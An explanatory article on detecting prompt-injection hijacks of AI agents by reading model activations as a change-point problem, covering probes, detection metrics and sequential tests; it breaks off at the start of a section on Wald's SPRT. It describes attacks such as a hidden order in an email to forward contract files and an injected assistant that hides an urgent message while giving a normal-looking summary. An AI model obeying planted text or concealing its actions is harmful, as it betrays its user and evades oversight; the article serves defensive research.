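# Detecting a hijacked language model from its activations as a change-point problem

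## Hijacked models and the activations that record them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text comes next. Developers now build these models into agents, which are systems that let the model call tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, open a web page, run code or send a message. The model writes a tool call as text, ordinary software runs it, and the result returns to the model as more text. An agent may repeat this loop dozens of times before it answers its user, and much of the text it reads in the process is written by strangers.

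Prompt injection exploits that exposure. An attacker gets instructions into the model's input, and the model carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who is usually trying to override the application developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a web page, email, code file or other content that the model will read while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023).

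If the attack works, the model is hijacked, meaning that it pursues the attacker's instructions instead of its user's task. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the word in much the same way, counting a test agent as hijacked if the agent completes the attacker's task.

### A planted order in an email

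Take an assistant that can read its user's mail and files and can send messages. The user asks it to summarise an email from a supplier. Someone has written into that email, in white letters on a white background, an order to forward the user's contract files to an outside address. Events then run in this order:

1. The user's request. The model reads "summarise this message", which is the only instruction it ought to follow.
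2. Harmless text. The model calls a tool to open the email and reads some paragraphs about delivery dates.
3. Planted text. The model reads the order to forward the files.
4. The model's reasoning. Many models write working notes before they act. Here the model either sets the order aside or starts to treat it as part of the job.
5. The harmful tool call. The model writes a call that sends the files, the mail software executes it, and the files are gone.

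At the third step no harm has happened, and a robust model will read the order and continue summarising. An alarm after the fifth step can only help with cleanup. A detector therefore has to raise the alarm between these two steps, and the interval can be short.

The user is poorly placed to notice a hijacking. Dziemian and colleagues built a scenario close to this one, in which a spoofed marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark an urgent deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack they show, the assistant does so and then gives the user a pleasant, ordinary-looking summary. In 32 of their 41 scenarios, the scoring checked for this kind of concealment as well as for the harmful action. The log of tool calls would reveal the attack, but Dziemian and colleagues observe that such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect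 in practice.

Attackers still hijack current agents, at rates that differ widely between models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built and ran, with 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. An attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the most robust model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. Gray Swan chose attacks that had transferred well from one model to another, so these rates apply to strong attacks and don't estimate the share of real emails that hijack an assistant. Fable 5.1's failures came mostly from agents that operate a screen and mouse (4.1%), while its rate for tool-calling agents, the kind in the email example, rounded to zero.

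Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails containing text designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. This is evidence that attackers are trying the method, but it provides little evidence of how many attempts worked.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

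A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the email and its own earlier output as one continuous sequence. CAISI describes this as the latest form of an old computer security problem in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, and an attacker supplies data that contains instructions.

Older systems often solved this problem structurally. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) draws a comparison with some operating systems, which let a region of memory be writable or executable but never both, so that nothing an outsider writes there can run as a program. Language models have no equivalent rule. Developers put markers around each part of the input to show whether it came from the user or from a tool, and they train models to give the parts different weight. But the markers are more text in the same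 sequence, and any effect they have comes from training. Training can make models obey planted text only rarely, but it can't rule this out as a memory rule does.

The planted sentence also doesn't have to look malicious. "Forward the contract files to this address" is an ordinary request when the user makes it. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore define the problem by where an instruction came from rather than by what it asks for. By their definition, a model that follows even a harmless order found in a document has malfunctioned. A filter that searches text for malicious content may therefore miss a planted instruction. A detector could instead examine how the text affects the model that processes it, which requires knowing what happens inside the model.

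### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately.

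In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. Write h(t, ℓ) for the vector at token t after layer ℓ, and u(t, ℓ) for what layer ℓ contributes there. Then

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ − 1) + u(t, ℓ).

The running sum h is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a vector taken partway up includes what all the layers below have added. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes at a token, and it is usually taken from the residual stream. The last layer's vector at the final token determines the model's prediction of the next token.

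Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the twentieth token depends only on the first twenty. In the email example, the activations over the user's request and the delivery dates are the same whether or not an order to forward files comes later. The activations therefore form a record in time order, and the two cases can differ only from the first planted token onward.

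### Probes, and how to count their mistakes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant to get a score, w·h + b. Training the probe fits the weights to examples with known labels, such as emails with and without planted instructions, and doesn't change the language model.

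Such probes can separate the two kinds of text very well in tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues applied a linear probe to activation deltas, the differences between a model's activations before and after it reads outside text, and reported an AUROC above 0.99 on six language models from 2024. They trained the probe without any jailbreaks or malicious instructions, and it still detected them in the test data. Their labels showed whether a text contained a planted task but not whether the model would obey it, which is what matters for the email assistant.

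The word "probe" has a looser use in industry. Anthropic uses "prompt injection probes" for safeguards that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, but the name alone doesn't show whether they read activations or text.

To illustrate the usual measures of a detector with made-up numbers, suppose it monitors 10,020 email tasks, of which 20 are hijacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
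| Hijacked tasks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless tasks | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of hijacks that the detector catches. Here it is 18 out of 20, or 90%.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless tasks that set off an alarm, which here is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. It does not depend on the number of hijacks.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Here 18 of the 118 alarms are right, so precision is about 15%, and someone who investigates every alarm will spend most of their time on false alarms. If the test had contained 10,000 hijacks, the same recall and false-positive rate would have produced a precision of 99%, so a precision figure means little without the share of hijacks in the data.

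AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. It summarizes performance over every threshold, including many that nobody would use.

That last property can mislead. A detector that scores 1% of harmless emails above every attack and the other 99% below every attack has an AUROC of 0.99. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only one harmless email in a thousand must set the threshold among those top-scoring emails, above every attack, and will catch none. An AUROC like the one Abdelnabi and colleagues obtained shows that activations carry a strong signal, but it does not by itself show that a detector with a tolerable number of false alarms would catch many attacks.

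### From a finished text to a running stream

All of these measures suit a classifier that receives a complete text and decides once whether it is an attack. But the email assistant reads, reasons and acts in sequence, so someone has to decide after each step whether to let it continue, before the text is complete.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts the shift as one from asking "Is this answer good?" to asking "Has the system's behavior changed?" The second question has a long history in statistics, chiefly in factories, where an inspector samples a production line and wants to know soon when the machine has slipped out of adjustment. It has a standard form. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the readings, each one an element of the stream, taken at a token, a tool output or a turn of the conversation. Up to some unknown moment they follow one distribution.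 From reading ν onward they follow another, and ν is the change-point. After each reading the detector computes a number W from everything it has seen so far, and it raises the alarm at

τ = the first t at which W(x₁, …, x_t) > b,

where b is a threshold that the operator has set in advance. Statisticians call τ a stopping time, because the decision to stop at t uses only the readings up to t. Recipes for W, among them the SPRT and CUSUM, differ mainly in how they combine old evidence with new.

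A detector of this kind can fail by raising the alarm before anything has changed or by raising it late. The detection delay is the number of readings between ν and τ, and standard classification metrics don't measure it. A classifier that labels the email task a hijack only after reading the entire log still gets full credit for recall, even though the files have already been sent.

One could run an ordinary classifier after every reading and stop at the first positive. This is a valid change detector, but it keeps no information from earlier readings, and its false alarms accumulate. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless readings and the errors are independent, a harmless task with 200 readings has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. For a stream, a more informative measure is the average run length to false alarm (ARL0), the mean number of readings before an alarm when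 nothing has changed. Here the ARL0 is 100 readings, half the length of the task.

Xie treats the observable history of prompts, responses and tool results, rather than activations, as the natural object to monitor, because internal representations differ from model to model and the people running a system often can't access them. Anyone who rents a model through a programming interface that returns only text cannot build the detector described here. For those who do have access, two facts about hijacks favor activations. First, Xie's stream has one entry per completed interaction, and for the email assistant a completed interaction may already include the harmful call. Second, attackers try to keep the visible record clean. Abdelnabi and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer activations, since the model's output could hide that it had received or executed a planted task.

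Detecting a change in a stream requires a baseline. A factory can use months of good output, but an assistant has no typical task to compare with. Users ask for summaries, translations, bookings and many other things, and the activations for a translation differ from those for a summary even without an attack. A baseline averaged over all users would have to be wide enough to cover this variation, and a hijacked model's activations could easily fall within that range.

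Using the model's own state before the injection as the reference avoids much of this difficulty. When the assistant opens the supplier's email, it has already read the user's request but nothing untrusted, so its activations reflect the current task and context. The attacker's text cannot change those activations, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Abdelnabi and colleagues used this state as their anchor because they did not want to assume a fixed list of tasks.

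The baseline still moves when the model reads harmless text. Paragraphs about delivery dates change the activations too, as does a switch from English to German or from prose to a table of prices. A detector that raised an alarm whenever the activations departed from their state after the user's request would do so at the first line of nearly every email. The detector therefore needs a measure of how far, and in what directions, harmless text usually moves the activations from that state.

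## Choosing the event to detect and where in the model to read

Designers have to choose which event should trigger the alarm before they can measure how far harmless text usually moves the activations. In the email example, the alarm could trigger when the model reads the planted order (exposure), when it begins to treat the order as part of its job (adoption), which is when a hijack starts, or when it writes the harmful call (action).

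Each event has its own change-point. Let ν_E be the first reading that contains planted text, ν_A the first reading at which the model pursues the planted goal, and ν_X the reading at which it writes the harmful call. Then

ν_E ≤ ν_A ≤ ν_X,

and a model that ignores the order never reaches ν_A or ν_X at all. An alarm between ν_E and ν_A is early if the model goes on to obey and false if it doesn't. The same detector can therefore score very well or very badly depending on which event its evaluators count.

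### Exposure, adoption and action

Exposure is the easiest event to label, because the experimenters planted the text and know where it is. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied it in eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran the models as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in tool results during simulated banking, travel booking and office work. They took one reading just before each model turn and labelled it positive if the latest tool result contained an attack, whether or not the model then obeyed.

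A linear probe predicted this label well in settings it wasn't trained on. Dong and colleagues trained it on eight combinations of task environment, attack and developer's instructions, and tested it on sixteen combinations in which all three were new. AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the models, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The probe's scores slightly overstate its performance, because for each model they report the layer that did best on that same test. The probe needs little variety in its training data. For GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, training on just one combination still gave an AUROC of 0.944.

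Probes also detect the exposure signal in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, scoring 0.964 on Qwen3-8B and 0.945 on Qwen3.5-9B. A strong exposure signal is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will follow the planted order. The finished Qwen3-8B has the signal too, and attacks still succeeded against it 47.2% of the time in the hardest settings. Dong and colleagues examined the written reasoning on 634 turns that the probe had flagged. On some turns the risk never appeared in the reasoning, and on others it did but the model went ahead anyway.

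The gap between exposure and adoption is widest on robust models. In the same study, attacks on Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. A perfect exposure detector on such a model would raise about sixty alarms for every hijack. If each alarm stopped the agent, anyone who could email the user could shut it down.

An exposure alarm makes more sense when the response to it interferes little with ordinary tasks. When their alarm fired, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning passage at the start of the model's reasoning for that turn and the next three. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 65.6% to 69.1%. Inserting the passage at every turn stopped about as many attacks but lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed to 54.3%.

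A blocking alarm ought to detect adoption, which nobody can observe directly. The model's written reasoning is a poor guide to it. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) searched the reasoning of hijacked Qwen2.5-14B agents for words such as "suspicious" or "should not". They found explicit resistance in 6.2% of the hijacks, and in all of those the agent still made the harmful call.

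The usual substitute is to read the activations before the model's next call and label the reading by what that call does. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, did this with a linear probe trained to recognise unauthorised actions in simulated office tasks. The probe initially failed to detect AgentDojo's injections. The researchers attribute this to the agents mistaking an order signed in the user's name for the user's own, so that nothing in their activations marked the action as forbidden. After they refitted the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it separated agents that were following an injection from agents that had only read one, and from agents doing ordinary work, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.98. This is good evidence that activations carry information about whether an agent is following an injection, as well as whether it has read one, though a builder has to train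 the probe specifically to detect the former.

Action is the most clearly defined event. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) places the security failure at the moment when an unauthorised call reaches the software that executes it. By that definition, a model can read an order planted in an email, discuss it and even use other facts from the email without any violation. The definition also avoids treating every influence of outside text on the model's actions as a hijack. For example, if the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, the account number has to come from the email. For a live detector, though, action is mainly useful for labelling earlier activation readings.

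### Hijacks that stop, wait or never begin

The inequality above describes how a hijack starts. It leaves out how one ends. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, built a data set that covers both. It contains 12,536 synthetic agent runs with 71,024 steps, where a step consists of the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the result. Every step carries one of four labels:

- B, benign: the step serves the user's task.
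- I, injection point: the tool result contains a planted order that the agent later acts on.
- H, hijacked: the action serves the attacker.
- F, failed injection: the tool result contains a planted order that the agent refuses.

The labels can occur only in certain sequences, and each kind of attack has its own.

| Pattern | Example of a labelled run | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | B B I H H | Works for the attacker until the run ends |
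| Partial hijack | B I H B B | Obeys for one or two steps, then returns to the user's task |
| Delayed hijack | B I B B H B | Continues the user's task for a while before it obeys |
| Resisted injection | B B F B B | Reads the order and carries on |

Partial and delayed hijacks are much harder to detect from superficial features of a run than full hijacks are. A logistic regression on such features caught 88.0% of full hijacks, 23.1% of delayed ones and 8.2% of partial ones.

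Change-point methods usually assume that the stream changes once and stays changed. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, explain why a single change-point index can't describe these runs. An agent that complies for two steps and then recovers has two change-points. In a delayed hijack, the injected order arrives at one step and the behaviour changes at a later one, while in a resisted injection the order arrives but the behaviour doesn't change. If a builder trained a probe on the partial hijack in the table and labelled every step from the H onward as hijacked, two of those three labels would be wrong.

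Pinjari and Saint-Germain's detector, DriftNet, labels each step separately. It found the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked test runs, caught 98.6% of partial and 93.2% of delayed hijacks, and flagged none of 218 resisted attacks. Those runs are synthetic and come from a single generator, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that a simple lookup of the identities in the data already classifies runs with 86% accuracy. DriftNet also reads the text of finished logs, so it has the later steps when it labels the step where the order arrived. The difference between I and F depends entirely on those later steps, so a live detector has to predict which label applies.

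A single change-point can still work for an alarm that must precede the harm, if the builder places it where the model first adopts the attacker's instruction and labels each training reading by whether the model is hijacked at that step. The return to harmless behaviour does affect evaluation, because in a partial hijack an alarm two steps late would arrive when the agent is already back on the user's task.

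### Activation deltas: before and after the outside text

The origin of the approach is TaskTracker, the tool that Abdelnabi and colleagues released in 2024 with their work on task drift. It compares two activations from the same model:

1. Put the user's request into a fixed template. The template ends by asking the model to list the requests that it is about to carry out, and breaks off where the list would begin.
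2. Run the model over this text and keep the activation at the last token, h_before. The model never writes the list.
3. Add the outside text to the request, wrap both in the same template, run the model again and keep the new activation at the last token, h_after.
4. Subtract to get the activation delta, δ = h_after − h_before.
5. Give δ to a logistic regression, which is a linear probe that turns its output into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·δ + b)).

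The template encourages the model to represent its current instructions at the last token. The subtraction then removes much of what is specific to the user's request. The method requires two additional passes through the model, though the pass over the request alone is short. Abdelnabi and colleagues found on Mistral 7B that single-layer probes did as well without the template, which would let a builder reuse passes the agent already makes.

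The AUROC above 0.99 comes from the best layer of each of the six models (Phi-3 and Llama-3 in two sizes each, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B). The lowest layer scored only 0.616 to 0.829, so the signal depends on more than the presence of certain words. A test on the smaller Phi-3 model supports this. Some documents contained a question as a direct order ("please answer"), and others had the same question as a natural part of the prose. Probes on early layers could barely tell the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.577 at layer 7, but the AUROC rose to 0.997 at layer 23.

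The probes scored lower on harder material. A private set of about 13,000 examples included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, unusual encodings, computer code and synthetic emails. On this set, the probe for the larger Phi-3 model reached 0.934, below the 0.959 of a commercial text classifier trained on similar data. When Abdelnabi and colleagues retrained the probe on data of that kind, it reached 0.989. The lower score was therefore largely due to the training examples, so a builder will probably need examples from the application itself.

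The experiment most relevant to change detection tracks the signal through a text word by word. Here Abdelnabi and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with a small network that maps activations to new vectors. They trained it so that the vector for a request plus clean text lies close to the vector for the request alone, and the vector for a request plus poisoned text lies far away. The score is the distance between the vectors with and without the text. On Mixtral 8x7B, this distance began to rise when the injected instruction began and kept rising as the model read more of it. The average over 2,300 poisoned examples rose in the same way. In a clean example, the distance fluctuated within a lower range.

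The stream therefore drifts over the length of the injected sentence, whereas the textbook change-point model assumes a jump from one level to another. A reading taken a few words after ν_E will show only part of the change, which favours either waiting until the end of the text or adding up evidence over the words.

The distance reflects whether the model has read an injected instruction more than whether it has adopted it. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the attacks, used GPT-4 to check whether the model had executed each planted task, and found comparable distances for executed and ignored tasks. Another of their experiments is partial evidence against this reading. They had Mixtral summarise 1,000 real chatbot conversations, which are full of harmless requests, under three prompts that warned it with increasing force not to follow instructions in the text. The average distance fell from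 1.15 to 1.03 and then to 0.54, about the level of clean text. How the model has been told to treat outside instructions evidently affects its activations. But a deployed assistant usually works under one fixed prompt, so the comparison of executed and ignored injections is the better guide for that setting.

### Movement across the turns of a conversation

TaskTracker compares two states. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, follows a whole path. His attacker is the user, who builds trust over several turns, steers the conversation and only then makes a harmful request. At each user turn t, the detector takes the activation v_t at the last token of the conversation so far and computes five numbers from the path:

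- Drift magnitude, d_t = ‖v_t − v_{t−1}‖, the distance moved since the previous turn.
- Cosine similarity between v_t and v_{t−1}, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
- Cumulative drift, C_t = d_2 + d_3 + … + d_t, the length of the path so far.
- Drift acceleration, d_t − d_{t−1}.
- Mean drift, C_t / (t − 1).

If the activation moves by 3, 4 and then 11 units over four turns, then at the fourth turn the drift magnitude is 11, the cumulative drift 18, the acceleration 7 and the mean drift 6. A classifier made of 300 small decision trees takes these numbers and v_t itself as input, and flags the conversation if the estimated probability of an attack exceeds 0.5 at any turn.

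On synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, adding the five numbers raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% false positives. Kulkarni attributes this to each phase of an attack moving the activation to a new region, which makes the path longer than in an ordinary conversation. When the attacker's steering phase was extended, the detector flagged 66% to 83% of attacks before the first openly harmful turn, compared with 22% to 26% in the original set.

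After training on synthetic data alone, the probe raised false alarms on 99.1% of the harmless conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Real people change the subject, come back to it, paste in code and switch languages, so the paths of their conversations are presumably long for reasons unrelated to attacks.

Training on a mixture of sources fixed most of this. Kulkarni combined 1,125 synthetic conversations with 1,200 from LMSYS and 300 from a public set of multi-turn attacks. The best of four models, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 89.4% of attacks with 2.4% false positives on a held-out mixture of all three sources. Detection was weaker on the real conversations, at between 47% and 71%. The improvement also depended on having real harmless data, since removing the LMSYS conversations from training raised the false-positive rate on them to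 100%.

Cumulative drift can only grow, so it will eventually make any long enough conversation look like an attack. Kulkarni dropped the turn number t from the inputs because it let the classifier use length as a shortcut. But the classifier can still recover t, since cumulative drift divided by mean drift equals t − 1, and validation has to catch this kind of confound.

The numbers don't apply to the email assistant, whose attacker writes in tool outputs and may need only a single one. An agent's ordinary work also has phases, such as searching, reading and writing, and each may change the activations a lot. Anyone building trajectory features for an agent would first have to measure those harmless changes on the agent's real tasks.

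### Change across layers within one pass

"Trajectory" can also mean the path formed by the updates u(t, ℓ) that successive layers add at a single token. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) looks for unusual updates along this path at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

The calculation begins with clean examples, 200 in most of their tests. For every layer, the detector learns the mean μ_ℓ and the standard deviation σ_ℓ of each number in the update. A new prompt then receives one distance per layer,

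s_ℓ = ‖(u_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖,

where the division applies to each number separately, so that a modest shift counts heavily if clean text hardly ever causes it. The detector rescales the distances to put all layers on a common footing and combines them into one score, D, with a correction for layers that usually vary together. It raises an alarm if D exceeds the level that about 10% of clean examples exceed.

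Min and colleagues tested injections in emails and in questions about computer code, on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The detector caught every attack that used planted text, in all eight combinations of model and setting. It also caught every attack that planted malicious code in emails, where code looks out of place. When the malicious code was planted in code questions, the detection rate ranged from 43% on Llama-3 to 100% on the largest model. For these tests they calibrated the detector on clean examples from the same setting, which is close to the best case for a method that measures departure from normal.

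A jump at layer 20 shows where in the computation something unusual happened, but not when in the task, because all the layers belong to one reading. The score therefore has no change-point of its own. To detect a change over time, a builder would compute D at each reading and monitor the resulting series. The original threshold would then be far too low. With 10% false positives and independent readings, a false alarm would come after 10 readings on average (an ARL0 of 10). In the original tests of hidden backdoors in models, the false-positive rate was higher, averaging between 12.5% and 15.7%.

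Calibrating this method requires no examples of attacks, so it depends less than the methods above on guessing what attackers will write. But it may respond to anything unusual, including a harmless email in an odd format.

### Which token to read

After choosing an event, builders have to decide where to read the activations. Where they read sets the number of readings before the harm and affects which event can be detected from them.

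Reading at every token gives the shortest possible delay, and the word-by-word experiment suggests that there is a signal to follow from token to token. But at the same ARL0, it also produces more false alarms per email. With an ARL0 of 10,000 readings, a detector raises a false alarm every 10,000 emails on average if it reads once per email, but about every 17 emails if it reads every token of 600-token emails. Neighbouring tokens also share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and 600 of them carry much less evidence than 600 independent readings would. A recurrent probe, which carries a memory from one token to the next, is one way to smooth the scores.

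The end of a tool output is a natural place for a single reading, because the model has processed the whole text but has not yet acted. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the reading there, but gives the model only the outside text, without the user's request. It applies a linear probe to the activation at the last token. The probe detects whether the text contains an instruction, on the assumption that data shouldn't contain any.

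Across Zou and colleagues' benchmarks, PIShield averaged 0.5% false positives and missed 1.4% of attacks. They ran TaskTracker on the same data, and it wrongly flagged 86% and 71% of the clean examples in two long-document sets. Length is a likely cause, because PIShield's training texts ran up to 10,000 words, whereas TaskTracker's clean training texts were single paragraphs. Retraining TaskTracker on long documents might fix much of this problem, as retraining did on the private set.

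Leaving out the user's request can also help detect planted orders that stay close to the user's own task. An instruction to answer the user's question wrongly, for example, may cause little drift, but it is still an instruction. The disadvantage is that real emails are full of instructions to people, such as "Please return the signed form by Friday". The clean benchmarks consist largely of passages for answering questions, so they don't show how often such sentences would trigger an alarm. A probe that never receives the request also can't account for a user having said "follow the steps in this document".

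Because PIShield looks only at the outside text, it can run on a separate, smaller model. Similarly, when Dong and colleagues fed Qwen3-8B logs of whole agent runs by other models, its probe detected exposure about as well as each model's own probe. Using a separate model would help people who rent a closed model and can't obtain its activations. This is unlikely to work as well for adoption, because the smaller model's activations show how that model responds to the order, and the rented model may respond differently.

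Evidence for exposure is strongest at the start of the model's turn, immediately after the tool output. Dong and colleagues compared positions on two Qwen models and found the strongest signal around the marker that opens the turn. The signal could persist through the reasoning but weakened once the model had written a tool call.

Zhu and colleagues compared detection at the position where poisoned tool content enters with detection at the position where the model commits to a function call. They used AgentDojo's banking tasks and set the threshold at 5% false positives. Detection worked better at the earlier position on all three models.

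| Model | Hijacks caught at the tool input | Hijacks caught at the function call |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.1% | 53.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 98.7% | 67.0% |

These results don't show that one should always read early, because the probes may have detected the planted text rather than the hijacking. They had to separate hijacked runs from runs in which the agent kept to its task. On LLaMA3-8B every attack succeeded, so none of the negative examples can have included an injection that the model read and resisted. A probe that detected only the presence of planted text would have done equally well on that model, and planted text is easiest to detect just after it arrives. Most attacks on the other two models also succeeded, so resisted injections can have played at most a small part there.

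Fayyazi and colleagues obtained the opposite result when they tried to predict what the agent would do. In their office tasks, a probe that read just after the agent learned the decisive fact predicted a later unauthorised action only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.580. Reading after the agent's reasoning but before its tool call raised the AUROC to 0.941. These tasks contained no injections, so the size of the difference may not carry over to hijacked agents. The two studies are consistent if early activations mostly reveal what the model has read and later ones mostly reveal what it is going to do.

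Part of the decision may exist slightly earlier. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave Qwen3-8B pairs of prompts differing in one verb, where one prompt led to a tool call and the other to a text answer. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other and traced the choice to the final position of the prompt, before any output. The experiment doesn't show when a model decides whose instruction the call will serve, and a model that reasons at length may decide that only while it writes.

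Waiting for the agent's reasoning delays detection and also reduces the advantage of reading activations, because the reasoning often states the plan and monitors that read text then do about as well. In Fayyazi and colleagues' comparison, a language model that read the agent's reasoning scored 0.944 and a simple text classifier scored 0.934. The remaining reasons to use activations at this position are that monitoring them takes little compute and that the agent might conceal its plan in the written reasoning.

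The speed of real hijacks limits all of these choices. Across the nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of hijacked agents made the harmful call in their first action after reading the planted text. A detector that reads once after each tool output and once before each call has two readings to catch such a hijack. Adding up evidence from step to step can help with delayed hijacks and slow manipulation, but an immediate hijack has to be detected from those two readings or from the tokens between them.

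For the email assistant, a sensible starting point is to read the activations both after the email and before the call, and to keep the two readings in separate streams, because harmless activations at the end of an email and at the end of a chain of reasoning follow different distributions. The reading after the email can trigger a minor response, such as a warning or a closer check, and the system can use the reading before the call to decide whether the call goes ahead. The table lists the alternatives.

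| Choice | Event it suits | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | Exposure, and adoption if the reasoning is included | Shortest delay, and several readings even in an immediate hijack | Many chances for a false alarm; neighbouring scores move together |
| End of the outside text, without the user's request (Zou and colleagues) | Exposure | One pass, no baseline, can run on a separate model | Can't take account of what the user asked for; ordinary instructions to people may trigger it |
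| End of the outside text, minus the state after the user's request (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | Exposure | Each task supplies its own baseline | Similar scores for executed and ignored orders; poor on long texts without suitable training |
| Start of the model's turn after a tool output (Dong and colleagues) | Exposure | Strong on new attacks and tasks; comes before any action | On a robust model, most correct alarms concern attacks that would have failed |
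| After the reasoning, before the tool call (Fayyazi and colleagues) | Adoption | Separates obeying an order from reading it; the call can still be blocked | Leaves little time; text monitors are about as accurate |
| Once per turn, with features of the path (Kulkarni) | Gradual manipulation by a user | Uses history that a single reading lacks | Needs real harmless conversations; too slow for a hijack that takes one step |
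| All layers at one token (Min and colleagues) | Unusual input of any kind | Needs only clean examples | High false-positive rate; needs repeated readings to show a change over time |

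## How sequential tests decide that a stream has changed

Each reading of the model's activations yields a score, and the detector needs a rule for when the scores justify an alarm. Statisticians developed the standard rules between the 1930s and the 1960s, many of them for factory inspection. The rules differ mainly in how many past scores they use and how much weight they give each one.

A small invented stream is enough to compare them. Suppose that scores from harmless readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and that a hijack raises the mean to 1. Real scores come from a trained probe and rarely fit a formula this well. The detector receives nine scores:

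0.2, −0.4, 0.1, 1.3, 0.8, 1.6, 0.9, 1.4, 1.1.

The hijack starts at the fourth reading. No score is remarkable by itself, since about one harmless reading in 18 scores above 1.6, the highest of them. The evidence of a change is the run of six fairly high scores.

### The evidence in one reading

Let f₀ be the probability density of scores before the change and f₁ the density after it. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is

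ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ).

For two normal distributions with means μ₀ and μ₁ and the same standard deviation σ, this simplifies to

ℓ(x) = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ²) · (x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2),

which in the example is x − 0.5. The fourth score, 1.3, contributes 0.8, because a score of 1.3 is e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as probable after the change as before it. A score of exactly 0.5 is no evidence either way.

In the example, ℓ averages −0.5 per reading before the change and +0.5 after it. For any two distributions that differ, the average is negative before the change and positive after it. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter by Basseville and Nikiforov, derives all of its detectors from this change of sign. The average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how much evidence a typical reading provides once the hijack has begun. For two normal distributions with standard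 deviation 1 and means μ apart, D = μ²/2.

### Shewhart's chart: the latest reading only

Walter Shewhart's control chart, the oldest of these rules, raises an alarm at the first reading that is extreme enough by itself:

τ = the first n at which ℓ(x_n) > b.

In the example, ℓ rises with x, so this is the same as setting a limit on the score. The original factory version compares the average of a batch of N measurements with a limit, which reduces the noise but delays any alarm until the end of the batch. Both versions ignore everything before the current reading or batch.

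With a limit of 2.75 on single scores, about one harmless reading in 336 raises a false alarm. None of the nine scores comes near that limit. Only 4% of hijacked readings exceed it, so the chart would take an average of 25 hijacked readings to raise an alarm.

For a given rate of false alarms, the chart nevertheless has the highest possible probability of raising an alarm at the very reading where the change occurs, according to proofs cited in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021). This matters for agents because Zhu and colleagues found that most hijacked agents make the harmful call in their first action after reading the planted text. If the detector gets only one reading before that call, detecting the change quickly over the next ten readings is too late to prevent it.

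The chart catches more hijacks at the first reading when the shift is larger. If hijacks moved the mean score to 3 instead of 1, the same limit would catch 60% of them at that reading, and at a mean of 4 it would catch 89%.

### Wald's SPRT: a choice between two fixed hypotheses

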